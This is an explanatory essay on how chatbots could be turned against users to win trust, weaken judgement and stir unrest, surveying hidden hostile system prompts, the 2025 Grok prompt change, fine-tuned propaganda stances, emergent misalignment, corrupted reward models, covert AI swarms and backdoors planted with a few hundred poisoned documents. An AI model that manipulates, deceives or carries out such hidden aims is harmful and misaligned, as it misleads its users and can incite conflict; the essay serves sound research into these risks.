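# Malicious use of chatbots to win trust, weaken independent judgement and stir up social unrest

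## The scenario, its three steps and the three ways to turn a chatbot against people

Chatbots are computer programs that converse in ordinary language. Hundreds of millions of people use them to look things up, draft letters, ask for advice or simply talk. Bad actors can exploit this habit. A bad actor here means a person, company, group or state that uses a chatbot to deceive or harm its users or their society. Researchers have been particularly worried about a scenario in which a chatbot wins its users' trust, the users gradually stop judging for themselves, and the bad actor then turns them against one another until unrest follows.

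An invented example shows the whole sequence. A political group secretly funds a free chatbot app for a town of 60,000 people. For a year the app only fills in benefit forms, gives bus times and explains letters from school, and it does these things well. Residents check its answers at first, then stop because the answers are right. Then the council announces that it will close one of the town's two clinics. When people in the northern district ask about the plan, the app tells them that southerners have been lobbying to save their own clinic at the north's expense. It tells southerners the same about northerners. Some of this is true. When users mention the local paper's calmer account, the app reminds them that the paper has been wrong before. Within weeks it is recommending the same public meeting to the angriest users on both sides. The meeting ends in a fight, followed by two nights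 of broken windows.

Trust, in this scenario, means that residents rely on the app's answers without checking them. Loss of independent judgement goes further, because residents no longer compare sources or ask who benefits, which leaves them few ways to detect a problem when the answers change. Unrest ranges from open hostility between groups to riots. Much of the research on unrest measures partisan animosity, which is dislike of the other party's supporters rather than disagreement over policy. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) gave an early version of the argument. The steps need not always come in this order. For example, the app may be able to incite someone who is already furious without first earning their trust through a year of accurate bus times.

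### Where a chatbot's behaviour comes from

Several parties shape what a chatbot produces, and the ways to corrupt it depend on which part each party controls. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, describes how developers build these systems in stages. Pre-training exposes a model to billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months on tens of thousands of specialised chips or more. Fine-tuning then trains the model further on a smaller set of examples to change its behaviour. A deployer (whoever puts the model in front of users, often a different company from the developer) then adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that users normally do not see. Many chatbots also search the web while answering.

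| Layer | What it contributes | Who controls it | Where an outsider can get in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Language and general knowledge | The developer | By publishing text that the developer later collects |
| Fine-tuning | Manner, refusals, special skills | The developer, or anyone with a copy of the model | By corrupting the examples |
| System prompt | Role, tone, permitted topics | The deployer | Normally nowhere |
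| Web search | Recent facts | The deployer switches it on; strangers write the pages | By publishing a page |

Instructions from these layers can conflict, so developers rank them. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, puts OpenAI's rules first, then the deployer's instructions, then the user's. Text from a web search has no authority unless a higher-ranked instruction grants it some. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out a similar arrangement for Anthropic's models, which should treat search results as information, not as commands.

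Most system prompts are dull. Askell and colleagues give the example of an airline that tells its customer-service chatbot not to discuss the weather, presumably so that customers don't mistake its remarks for an official forecast of delays. An article in Lawfare quotes a real instruction from a Claude model's prompt to leave out bullet points if the user asks, and adds that other labs keep their prompts private. The secrecy matters more here than the content. OpenAI acknowledges that users may not know such messages exist, and that users' goals may differ from the deployer's.

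Anthropic and OpenAI both limit how hidden instructions may be used. Anthropic lets deployers restrict or adjust Claude's help but not direct Claude against users' basic interests. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI promises never to use system messages to deliberately compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT. These commitments offer some reassurance to people who use those products, but both companies concede that their models do not always behave as intended, and the rules do not bind a bad actor who runs someone else's model on private machines.

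### What "misaligned" means here

AI researchers use the word "misaligned" in several senses. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) calls a system misaligned if it disproportionately favours one party at another's expense, such as the developer over the user or the user over society, or if it harms people while benefiting nobody. The sense here is narrower. A misaligned chatbot pursues an aim other than its user's, either because its provider designed it to or because an outsider tampered with it. Strictly speaking, the airline's chatbot serves the airline when it declines to talk about rain, but this is a limit on its help rather than an attack on the customer.

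A chatbot can also do harm through a fault that no one intended. The obvious example is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with what its user already thinks, which may arise by accident when fine-tuning rewards answers people like. A bad actor can exploit sycophancy without tampering with the chatbot. For example, a rumour spreads on social media, people ask a sycophantic chatbot about it, and the chatbot agrees with them. A study of sycophancy can therefore show how it affects people without showing whether anyone can deliberately direct that effect.

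### Three routes

On the purpose-built route, the chatbot's own provider, or whoever deploys it, sets it against its users, as with the app in the invented town. This route gives the bad actor the most direct control over the answers and the most access to the conversations. The cost varies widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that building a leading system from scratch takes hundreds of millions of dollars, which only rich companies and states can afford. But anyone can download an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its trained parameters, and fine-tune it. The same report mentions a model that reportedly cost about $10,000 to fine-tune on a stronger model's outputs, and other projects that needed as few as 1,000 examples. These projects were not malicious, so the figures only give a sense of scale. Renting a model and writing a system prompt is cheaper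 still, but the model's developer can then watch for abuse. An open-weight model runs outside that monitoring, its safeguards are easier to remove, and nobody can recall it. The hardest part of this route is probably getting people to install the app and keep using it.

The tainted-source route avoids that problem. Here an outsider corrupts an honestly run chatbot through its training data or the web pages it reads, and so exploits the trust that another organisation has earned. That trust can reach many people, as ChatGPT alone had 700 million weekly users by the time of the report. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* says that a few hundred malicious documents in the training data can create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour set off by a particular trigger, and that defending against this takes far more work than doing it. The documents must still get into a developer's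 training data and past its filters. A web page can take effect sooner, if the chatbot happens to fetch it. Treating search results as information rather than commands helps a chatbot resist hidden instructions on a page, but does much less against false claims, which it may still accept as information. However, the outsider cannot follow the conversation or choose the user, and may affect answers on only a few topics.

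In the covert-persona route, AI-run accounts pose as people in forums, comments or private messages, and their targets may never open a chatbot app. The bad actor needs a model, a supply of accounts the platform has not yet removed, and an audience. Getting content in front of people often costs more than producing it. This route most closely resembles older influence operations, which are organised attempts to sway opinion while hiding who is behind them. Because targets trust what appears to be another person, findings about how far people trust chatbots do not necessarily apply.

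### Persuasion, manipulation, deception

Persuasion is any influence aimed at changing what someone believes or does. Rational persuasion does this with reasons and evidence that the person can examine and reject. Manipulation is persuasion that bypasses or weakens a person's reasoning. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, and they treat deception, deliberately causing a false belief, as a special case of manipulation. Philosophers have debated whether deception is a kind of manipulation and whether manipulation has to be secret. Gabriel and colleagues think secrecy is common in manipulation but not essential to it. In the scenario, it is the bad actor who intends to deceive. A chatbot that makes up a bus time because of an ordinary error has not deceived anyone in this sense.

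True statements can be used to manipulate people. Gabriel and colleagues imagine an AI fitness assistant whose maker has trained it to maximise engagement. Suppose it tells a user that exercise is good for the heart, which is true and, for most people, a sound reason to go for a run. Now suppose the user has trained twice a day for a month and has a sore knee, and the assistant repeats the sentence but leaves out the risks of excessive exercise, because rest days lower engagement. The user now lacks the one fact needed to weigh the statement, because someone else gains from the omission. A fact-checker who reviewed each message separately would pass them all, so counting false statements is a poor way to measure manipulation.

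Manipulation damages epistemic agency, a person's control over how they form, test and revise their beliefs. It is unclear how much of this control people have to begin with. The philosopher Coeckelbergh (2025) asks whether people control how they form beliefs in the way they control their actions, and doubts that they can be responsible for beliefs shaped by influences beyond their control. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) distinguishes a narrow sense of the term, reflecting on and questioning one's own beliefs, from a broad one that includes contributing to shared knowledge and to the norms for judging evidence. The narrow sense is enough to describe the scenario's second step.

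People can give some of that control away just by changing their habits. A search engine lists conflicting pages and leaves the user to compare them, whereas a chatbot searches, compares and summarises for the user. *Position* (2026) argues that users who treat the result as an oracle hand over the judging of sources, and with it their epistemic agency. The argument draws on older research into automation bias, the tendency to accept a confident machine's recommendation and check less, especially under time pressure. This can happen without anyone believing anything false. The residents of the invented town lost some of their independence in the first year, when every answer was still correct.

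### The chain of conditions

For the scenario to end in unrest, six things have to happen:

1. The chatbot, or the false persona, reaches people.
2. They engage with it.
3. They trust it.
4. Their beliefs change.
5. They act on the changed beliefs.
6. Many of them act together.

A made-up example shows how quickly the number of people shrinks along such a chain. Suppose 20% of the town's 60,000 residents install the app (12,000) and half of those keep using it (6,000). Half of the regular users trust it on local politics (3,000). It changes the beliefs of one in ten of these (300), and one in twenty of those acts on the new beliefs (15).

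Doubling any one rate only doubles the estimate of 15 to 30 people, but the calculation can still understate the risk. The people who trust the app most may also be the readiest to act, and if so, multiplying average rates gives too low a figure. Even 15 people who turn up at the same place on the same night can start something that others join without having used the app. The sixth condition therefore depends more on people acting together at the same time than on how many there are.

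Each link needs its own evidence. Download figures show that an app reached people, not that they trusted it. For influence operations, analysts use the Breakout Scale, whose six levels describe how far an operation spread beyond its own accounts. Even a high level does not show that anyone changed their mind. Experiments can measure changes in belief, but the researchers supply the first two links themselves by recruiting the participants and sitting them down with the chatbot. Participants also risk little by changing an answer on a questionnaire, whereas in ordinary life being wrong has more serious consequences and people hear competing views. Akbulut and colleagues separately measure a model's attempts to manipulate, changes in belief and changes in behaviour, and this separation is worth keeping for every other kind of evidence too.

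### How to read the experiments

In a randomized experiment, researchers assign participants to groups by chance. This should make the groups alike on average in age, politics, stubbornness and everything else. One group might talk to a chatbot while another, the control group, reads plain information cards. If the groups later differ by more than luck can explain, the chatbot is the most likely cause.

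Many studies ask people to rate their belief on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after the experiment. Suppose the average rises from 40 to 55 in the chatbot group and from 40 to 43 in the control group. The chatbot's effect is 12 points, because the control group moved 3 points without it. That average could mean that everyone shifted by 12 points, or that one person in five shifted by 60 and the rest didn't move. The second pattern is more alarming if the concern is unrest.

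A percentage point (pp) is the difference between two percentages, so a rise from 20% to 30% is 10 pp, although it is also a 50% increase. Researchers often use the same unit for shifts on a 0–100 scale. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists seven experiments, among them a 12 pp shift in agreement on policy issues and a 40 pp rise in the errors people made in a sabotage task. These two figures measure different things, so they don't show that the second chatbot was three times as persuasive. A figure also depends on what the AI is compared with. In another of the seven experiments, AI-written text on policy moved readers by 9 pp and human-written text by 8 pp, so the AI's advantage over a human writer was 1 pp. With thousands of participants, even a difference that small can be "statistically significant", which means that luck alone would rarely produce it, whether or not it is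 important.

Finally, it matters when the researchers took the last measurement, because an opinion that someone reports a minute after the conversation may fade within days. But in one of the seven experiments, talking to an AI model lowered people's belief in a conspiracy theory by 16.5 percentage points, and the effect was still there two months later.

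## The theoretical case and the objections to it

An experiment can show that a chatbot changed people's minds without explaining why a chatbot should be more dangerous than a newspaper or a poster. Several authors have tried to explain it. Their arguments differ in emphasis, but they fit together roughly like this:

1. People change their minds mainly by talking with someone they trust, and much less through messages aimed at everybody.
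2. Such conversations used to take up a human being's time, so nobody could buy millions of them.
3. A chatbot can hold millions at once and adjust what it tells each person to how that person responds.
4. Whoever controls the chatbot chooses its aim, and users cannot see what the aim is.
5. So a bad actor with a chatbot can shift more people's beliefs, and shift them further, than one with a newspaper or a few hundred paid commenters.
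6. People who get their beliefs from different chatbots have less and less in common, which makes conflict between them more likely.

The first four are premises, the fifth is meant to follow from them, and the sixth is a further step that needs its own support. Hardly anyone disputes that chatbots can hold millions of conversations. The dispute is mostly about whether those conversations would work on people who have reason to be suspicious, and whether changed beliefs would lead to conflict.

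### A conversation that adjusts to the listener

Rosenberg (2023), in *The Manipulation Problem*, describes manipulation by chatbot as a loop in which the chatbot influences the user, senses the reaction, adjusts its tactics and repeats. Engineers call this feedback control. A thermostat, for example, measures a room's temperature and turns up the heat when it falls below the level the owner has set. With a manipulative chatbot, the person takes the place of the room, the target is a belief that a sponsor or a state wants the person to hold, and the person's messages are the temperature readings. Suppose a northern resident of the invented town shrugs at a claim about money but gets angry at one about ambulance times. The app stops mentioning money, keeps talking about ambulances, and stores the reaction for use next month. Rosenberg compares current campaigns on social media to "buckshot"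 and conversational agents to "heat seeking missiles".

Rosenberg acknowledges that human salespeople already do this, but argues that machines will read people better, from tiny facial movements, blood flow in the face and pupil size, and will learn over time which arguments work on each user. Reading faces requires a camera, so that advantage doesn't apply to a chatbot that only receives text. The argument about learning is stronger, because no salesperson remembers every conversation with every customer. Rosenberg also cites DeepNash, a program that learned to bluff at the board game Stratego, as evidence that AI can be strategic. But a program playing Stratego finds out whether it has won, while a persuader often doesn't find out whether the other person was convinced.

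This is a real difficulty for the loop, because a chatbot has only what people tell it, and people say things to be polite or to end the conversation. *Risks from AI persuasion* (Barnes, 2021) points out that an answer given straight after an attempt at persuasion is a poor training signal, since people don't always act on the beliefs they profess. Mercier, a cognitive scientist, gave an example of the difference to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast. Employees who have seen their boss shredding documents tend to keep quiet out of fear, but people who say that the CIA organised the 9/11 attacks don't seem afraid that the CIA will kill them for it. A provider with regular users could get round some of this by surveying them later or watching what they do.

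### Are people gullible?

The loop works only on people who are willing to believe what they are told. Sperber, Clément and colleagues proposed in *Epistemic Vigilance* (2010) that humans have mental mechanisms that guard against misinformation. They argued that communication lasts only if both sides gain from it on average, because listeners who were repeatedly exploited would evolve to stop listening. Humans rely on communication far more than other apes do, so they reasoned that humans must have ways of sorting good information from bad. In *How Gullible Are We?* (2017), Mercier reviewed the experimental evidence and concluded that people check a message against what they already believe, judge whether its source is competent and well-meaning, and weigh its arguments.

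One objection is that people evolved to deal with neighbours, not with strangers who can fund research into persuading them. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Mercier for 80,000 Hours, compared the problem to diet, saying that instincts that served our ancestors well serve us poorly with foods like Doritos. Mercier accepted the comparison but thought it showed how well people cope, since even most overweight people miss their calorie target by only about 10%. He thinks the bigger problem today is that people reject true information. People who refuse vaccines, for example, have all heard the correct information somewhere. But the diet comparison is less reassuring than Mercier suggests, because people become overweight through small errors repeated every day, and a patient bad actor would want to cause similar errors in judgement.

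Under this theory, people are also better protected against posters than against companions. Mercier thinks stubbornness makes sense when people can't tell where a message comes from and can't argue with its sender, but that with friends, family and colleagues, people mostly change their minds when they should. Harkness (2020) reports the same view, that arguments and relationships of trust change minds, while political adverts targeted at narrow groups have little or no effect on votes. A chatbot can argue, and after a year of daily use it may feel like an acquaintance. So the best-known case against mass persuasion supports the premise that conversation is what changes minds. It also gives some comfort, because a chatbot arguing for something false should run out of good arguments sooner than one arguing for something true.

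Users probably have the most trouble judging whether the source means well. They can test a chatbot's competence by asking about bus times, but they can't tell from its friendly manner what its operator wants. Magnus (2025), in *On trusting chatbots*, compares the ways people decide whether to believe more familiar sources and argues that chatbots present a new challenge. Mercier, in *Not Born Yesterday*, explains wild rumours and quack medicine as bugs in mechanisms that otherwise work well, but a bad actor may only need to exploit those bugs. Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review* accepts that people are discerning but doubts that this makes deception rare or unsuccessful. That seems right, since a careful buyer can still lose money to a seller with forged papers.

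### Hours of contact

Barnes agrees that short messages rarely change people's politics. Only about 5% of Americans switched their party leaning between 2011 and 2017, and the effects that studies have found from propaganda were small, such as 1 or 2 percentage points of vote share. But people in most of those studies had little exposure, for example a few minutes of television a week. Friends and partners spend far more time with a person and probably have far more influence, although good data are hard to find. Barnes therefore compares a persuasive chatbot to an opinionated and charismatic spouse.

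The essay defines three systems and roughly estimates the chance that a project with about $100 million could build each one at least a year before AI could plan strategically over long periods. The hardest to build (15%) would talk to people who know it may be lying and can leave whenever they like, and half of them would still trust it above other sources for the next few days. A companion bot (30%) would, after some months, leave half its users emotionally attached and sway their opinions as a spouse might. An assistant bot (also 30%) would be right about things users can check, until half of them relied on it for things they can't check and let it filter their news. Barnes calls these numbers "very made-up". The app in the invented town is an assistant bot and would not need superhuman eloquence.

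Hendrycks and colleagues worry more about companion chatbots, which learn personal details through the friendship or from the user's email. Whoever controls the chatbot can then use those details to tailor disinformation to that user. *Chatbot Epistemology* (Schneider, 2025) explains why users would not notice by comparing them to a frog in slowly heated water, although a footnote concedes that a real frog would apparently jump out. Models make things up, nobody can fully inspect how they work, companies store profiles of their users, and companions seem to return affection. Schneider argues that people get used to each of these separately and gradually lose their autonomy to the combination.

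Schneider's main example comes from early 2025, when dozens of people sent her and other experts transcripts of chats in which ChatGPT claimed to be "waking up" and suggested that they contact the experts about it. ChatGPT adapted its language to each user and made each feel singled out for a shared mission, and possibly millions of other chats went the same way. Nobody is known to have planned this, but Schneider fears that malicious actors could do it deliberately to get scores of people who have never met to do the same thing at the same time, including attacking politicians or ethnic groups. The episode shows that a chatbot's suggestions can lead to action, but emailing a professor takes little effort, and there is no count of the users who ignored the same suggestion.

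Another of Schneider's arguments, the challenge of diachronic justification, applies more directly to the town. An update changes a model, so evidence that last year's version was reliable does not show that this year's version is, even if both have the same name. If the app has been updated, the residents' year of correct bus times does not show that it is still reliable.

People's limited attention constrains all of this, because AI doesn't give them more time to read. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) points out that in the Russian Internet Research Agency's 2016 operation on Twitter, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, with no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Ten times as many posts might have reached the same 1%. A malicious companion or assistant avoids this problem once people have chosen it over honest rivals.

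Some authors reply that persuasion was never the goal. The Strategist's *Protecting truth in the era of AI mediation* describes hostile operations as attempts to weaken the standards people use to decide whom to trust, and Schroeder and colleagues note that the Russian agency also wanted to spread distrust. They may be right, but this view makes failure hard to recognise, since anyone can redescribe an operation that persuaded nobody as one that sowed doubt. Researchers would need to test the claim separately, for example by measuring trust in courts and newspapers before and after an operation.

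### What would count as damage

*AI and Epistemic Agency* (Coeckelbergh, 2025) distinguishes having control over one's beliefs from being able to exercise it. In an example the paper borrows from another philosopher, Claire grew up among racists, believes that white people are superior, and later learns that science gives no support for this. AI could make it harder for her to change her mind in three ways. A manipulator could use it to target her with propaganda. Recommendation systems could leave her in a bubble where she rarely meets other views. Or an AI could show her a correlation between skin colour and success without explaining its causes. Only the first requires a bad actor. In all three, Claire remains free to change her belief, but her surroundings make that freedom harder to exercise. *Democracy, epistemic agency, and AI* (Coeckelbergh, 2022) argues that theories of democracy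 assume citizens have some political knowledge, and that AI may weaken their control over how they acquire it.

Another test is whether the residents' beliefs during the town's first year were justified, meaning reasonable to hold, and theories of justification disagree about this. A reliabilist would count the beliefs as justified because the app usually produced true ones. An internalist would require the residents to have access to the grounds for their beliefs. In Schneider's version, this includes knowing how the answer came about and that nobody has tampered with the system, or having expert assurance of both. The residents had neither the knowledge nor the assurance, so their beliefs did not meet this requirement.

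False beliefs, unearned confidence, dependence on one source and loss of the habit of checking could all count as damage, and there may be other kinds. Each of these four can occur without the others, as four imaginary residents show. Amina reads the council's notice, the paper and the app, but all three repeat a misprint, so she has the wrong closing date despite her good habits. Boris also compares sources and has the right date, but he is certain that the council won't reverse its decision, which nobody can know yet. Carla's only source is the app, but she walks to the clinic to check the opening hours it gave her. Dev reads several sources and holds his views tentatively, but he never checks what he reads.

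A survey of false beliefs would pick out only Amina, even though her judgement is fine. The bad actor would prefer someone who relies on a single source, like Carla, and has Dev's habits. That person may hold no false beliefs until the source's answers change. Most people rely on one doctor, and this dependence counts as damage only if they would no longer notice the doctor starting to give bad advice.

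Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, use the word "Epistemia" for "the feeling of knowing without the labor of judgment", in which users gain confidence they haven't earned and stop checking the answers they get. They also argue that language models have no beliefs and no model of the world. That claim is much more contested, but the point about users doesn't depend on it.

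### Fabricated agreement

A bad actor who uses covert personas can imitate a crowd instead of building a long relationship. Schroeder and colleagues define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled accounts that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue a shared goal while varying their tone and content, adapt to reactions in real time, need little human oversight and can work across platforms. The reasons such a swarm might work don't show whether anyone has run one.

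Agreement among strangers is normally good evidence if the strangers are independent. Suppose a reader thinks it is 50% likely that southerners lobbied against the northern clinic, and strangers are right about such things 60% of the time. A stranger is then 1.5 times as likely to affirm the claim if it is true as if it is false (0.6 against 0.4), so one affirmation raises its probability to 60%. Each further independent affirmation multiplies the odds by 1.5, so five make them about 7.6 to 1, or 88%, and ten make them about 58 to 1, or 98%. But if one operator runs all ten accounts and would have posted the claim whether or not it was true, their agreement provides no evidence and the reader should stay at 50%.

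Each message was plausible and each account seemed to belong to a sensible person, so the reader who ends up at 98% has not been gullible in the ordinary sense. The accounts deceived the reader by appearing independent, and nobody can check their independence by reading one message carefully. Schroeder and colleagues make the same point about the "wisdom of crowds", the finding that many people's combined judgement can beat an expert's. Combining judgements works only if people judge separately, so that their errors tend to cancel out. The researchers add that people follow what their peers seem to approve of, often more than they follow evidence.

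Even slight suspicion should make a reader much less confident in a claim that everyone seems to support. Ten independent strangers who are each right 60% of the time would all affirm a true claim only about 0.6% of the time, so unanimous agreement is itself odd. If the reader allows a 1% chance that one operator runs all ten accounts and would push the claim whether or not it was true, the probability that the claim is true drops from 98% to about 61%. Few people do this arithmetic, but roughly this kind of vigilance would protect them, though it would also lead them to dismiss real crowds. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that some operators may welcome being caught, because exposure also spreads confusion.

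A swarm of chatbots can make opposing sides appear to agree, or it can give each side a different picture of events. The second use leads towards unrest.

### Rival chatbots and divided groups

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that persuasive AI could destroy people's shared sense of reality. People who can't tell whose AI to trust would retreat into like-minded groups and suspect any outside information of being a lie. Barnes describes a similar spiral, in which fear of manipulation gives people a reason to let themselves and their children use only chatbots that match their ideology. Hendrycks and colleagues also expect a few people or institutions to end up controlling trusted information whether AI is scarce or widespread, which makes their argument hard to test. If AI is scarce, they expect its few owners to spread their own account of events. If it is widespread, they expect so much disinformation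 that people turn back to a few authorities.

One natural objection is that other chatbots can counter the malicious ones. Someone in the northern district could ask a different app whether southerners really lobbied against the clinic, and it might find the council's minutes. Schroeder and colleagues doubt that well-meaning swarms could cancel out malicious ones, because outrage often spreads further than civil argument and honest campaigners cannot use impersonation or deceit. This reply works well for public feeds but less well for private chats, where there is no audience to reward outrage. In a private chat, a second chatbot helps only if the user consults it. Coeckelbergh uses the philosopher Nguyen's distinction between an epistemic bubble, which leaves other voices out, and an echo chamber, which teaches its members to distrust them. A second chatbot could fairly easily supply the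 voices missing from a bubble, but the app in the invented town was building an echo chamber when it reminded users that the newspaper had been wrong before.

### What each side predicts

A small average effect fits both theories, since vigilance predicts small effects and the theory of danger allows for large effects on a few people. Other results would distinguish the theories better. The predictions below extend each side's reasoning slightly beyond its published arguments.

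| What researchers can compare | If conversation is a special danger | If vigilance mostly works |
|---|---|---|
| The same false claim in a chat and in a leaflet | The chat persuades far more people, especially if it adjusts to their replies | The chat adds little once people ask for good reasons |
| A misleading chatbot and an honest one | Both move people about equally far | The honest one moves them further |
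| Users with and without a warning about a hidden aim | Trust hardly falls | Trust falls sharply |
| New users and users after several months | Checking declines and does not recover after errors | Checking declines while answers are right and returns after errors |
| One account and ten that agree | Belief rises with the number of accounts | Unknown accounts count for little, however many there are |
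| Users with and without a rival chatbot | Most ignore or distrust the rival | The rival undoes most of the effect |
| What people say and what they do | Changed beliefs lead to costly actions | People profess new beliefs but rarely take risks for them |

Predictions about unrest are harder to state, because theorists expect chatbots to push opinions in more than one direction. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (2026) lists belief homogenisation and belief reinforcement as separate risks. If millions of people get similar answers from a few similar models, their opinions should converge, and hostility between groups might fall. If chatbots instead strengthen what each user already believes, groups should move further apart. Surveys that follow the same users for several years could show which is happening, but they would not show whether hostile opinions lead to violence.

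## Technical tests and audits: can a chatbot be turned against its users?

The theories above assume that a chatbot will carry out a hostile aim. Commercial developers train their models to refuse, and researchers have tested whether they reliably do so. The researchers give a model bad instructions, training data or web pages, then count the bad answers. Auditors do much the same with finished products. Hardly any of this work involves the public, so it can show what a bad actor could build or corrupt, but not whether anyone would believe the result.

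### Instructions that users cannot see

Anyone can pay for access to a commercial model and put hostile instructions in its system prompt. In *Assessing the system instruction vulnerabilities of large language models*, Menz, Awaty and colleagues (2025) tried this on five leading models of the time, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They instructed each model to answer health questions incorrectly, such as whether sunscreen causes skin cancer, and to use a scientific tone and invented references. Natansh Modi, the lead researcher, said that 88% of all the answers were false, according to Karmactive's *AI Chatbots Generate 88% False Health Information When Manipulated, New Study Warns*. A user who asked about sunscreen would have seen a confident answer with references and no sign of the hidden instructions. Looking up the references would have exposed the fraud, but people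 who rely on a chatbot may stop checking its sources.

The team also tried the GPT Store, where OpenAI lets people without coding experience publish custom chatbots. The Daily Star's *Can AI chatbots easily be misused to spread credible health misinformation?* reports that they built a disinformation chatbot there, which is no longer in the store, and found two public ones that behaved similarly. The public chatbots produced health disinformation 97% of the time, according to RT Magazine's *AI chatbot safeguards fail to stop health disinformation*. Their makers may have believed what the chatbots taught, but users would have got the same answers if the makers had been malicious.

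These models date from 2024, and newer ones may resist better. *Cross-Sectional Evaluation of Medical Disinformation Safeguards in Consumer-Facing Large Language Model Platforms* found that ChatGPT and Claude resisted every type of request for health disinformation, while Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Gemini had substantial weaknesses. That audit tested ordinary consumer products, with the user asking for the false material, so it is most relevant to the covert-persona route, in which a bad actor asks a model to write posts. It doesn't show how the same models respond when the malicious instructions come from the deployer, as they did when researchers at King's College London built malicious chatbots for an experiment.

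### Grok in 2025

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, answers questions in public on the social network X. In May 2025 it began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. xAI said, in a statement reprinted by IT-Online, that someone had made an unauthorised change to the bot's prompt on 14 May. The change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic" and broke the company's policies. It also bypassed xAI's review process, and the company did not disclose who was responsible, as Neowin noted in *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts*.

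An instruction to give a particular answer on a political topic is unlikely to be an accident, so somebody presumably wanted Grok to give that answer, but nothing xAI published establishes why. Grok produced what it presented as the instruction, which required it to accept the genocide narrative as real and to work it into unrelated answers. *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* rightly warns that a language model's account of its own instructions is unreliable. If the wording was roughly right, though, the change came to light so quickly because it affected unrelated answers. An instruction that applied only to questions about South Africa would have been much harder to spot.

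In February xAI had already blamed an unauthorised change when Grok briefly censored certain sources, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. Grok also questioned the historical consensus on the Holocaust death toll, and xAI had not clarified whether the May change was the cause when The Decoder published *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). That article's headline refers to a later episode, in which xAI withdrew further prompt changes after Grok gave racist replies. This episode is weaker evidence of intent than the one in May, because racist output after a prompt change doesn't show that anyone wanted it.

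After the May incident, xAI promised stricter reviews and round-the-clock monitoring, and began publishing Grok's system prompts. Outsiders can now check the prompts for hostile instructions, provided that the published version is the one in use. None of these reports measured whether Grok changed anyone's opinion. They do show that changing a few lines of text, without retraining, altered what a mass-market chatbot told the public.

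### Fine-tuning and its side effects

If a system prompt isn't enough, a bad actor can fine-tune a model. Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals, and researchers have used it to produce a version of GPT-4o that would argue for conspiracy theories. It can also give a model a fixed opinion. In *Propaganda AI*, researchers used a small set of biased texts to implant a stance that appeared whenever a certain concept came up, without the need for a secret password.

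Fine-tuning can also have effects its author didn't plan. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of insecure computer code written in response to requests that hadn't asked for it. The models then gave malicious advice, acted deceptively or expressed hostile preferences on matters unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. ("Misaligned" is broader here than elsewhere, because it includes aims that nobody chose.) *Follow the Gradient* (2026) recounts that the effect did not appear in models trained on secure code, or in models trained on insecure code presented as teaching material. Since the teaching examples also contained insecure code, the code can't be the whole cause, and its apparent purpose seems to matter.

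*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) found that the effect holds across model families, sizes and fine-tuning methods, though its form varies with the training data. Training on insecure code tends to produce models that seek control and violate privacy, while training on wrong advice produces models that recommend harmful things. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that the misbehaviour is broad but uneven, and that a model's internal activity on a question before the harmful training partly predicts how badly it will answer afterwards.

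*Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) extends the finding to reward models, which score answers so that developers can train chatbots to give higher-scoring ones. The researchers fine-tuned reward models on 1,000 pairs of answers in which the harmful answer was marked as better. One model's preference for harmful answers rose from 0% to between 86% and 97% across seven subjects the training had not covered, while harmless training of the same kind had no such effect. A chatbot trained with a corrupted reward model might learn the same preferences, but testing this would require a separate experiment.

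Researchers still disagree about why the effects of such narrow training spread to other behaviour. One explanation in *Follow the Gradient* is that general bad behaviour is easier for a model to learn than one specific bad habit, partly because it is better represented in the text the model first learned from. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* points out that each explanation is based on different models and data, so nobody has yet been able to test them against one another.

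A bad actor could do a lot of damage with a small harmful dataset, including to an honest company that buys its training examples from a careless supplier. But the scenario requires a chatbot that stays pleasant and accurate on everyday questions, such as bus times, for a year. A chatbot that starts recommending dangerous things to people who ask about dinner will lose its users or attract press attention. The stance described in *Propaganda AI* would suit the purpose better because it is confined to one topic.

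### A few hundred poisoned documents

An outsider can't edit a commercial model's system prompt, but can publish text that its developer may later collect for training. Researchers used to assume that to poison a model, an attacker had to control some percentage of its training data, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens (the word fragments that models process), this would mean 260 million poisoned tokens.

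*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data to make the models produce gibberish whenever a certain trigger phrase appeared. A hundred documents did not work, but 250 worked at every size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, the 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of its training data.

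The team found the same pattern with a trigger that switched the model from English to German, and again in fine-tuning, where a trigger made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model, comply with harmful requests that it otherwise refused. The attack's success depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, and raising the amount of clean fine-tuning data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference.

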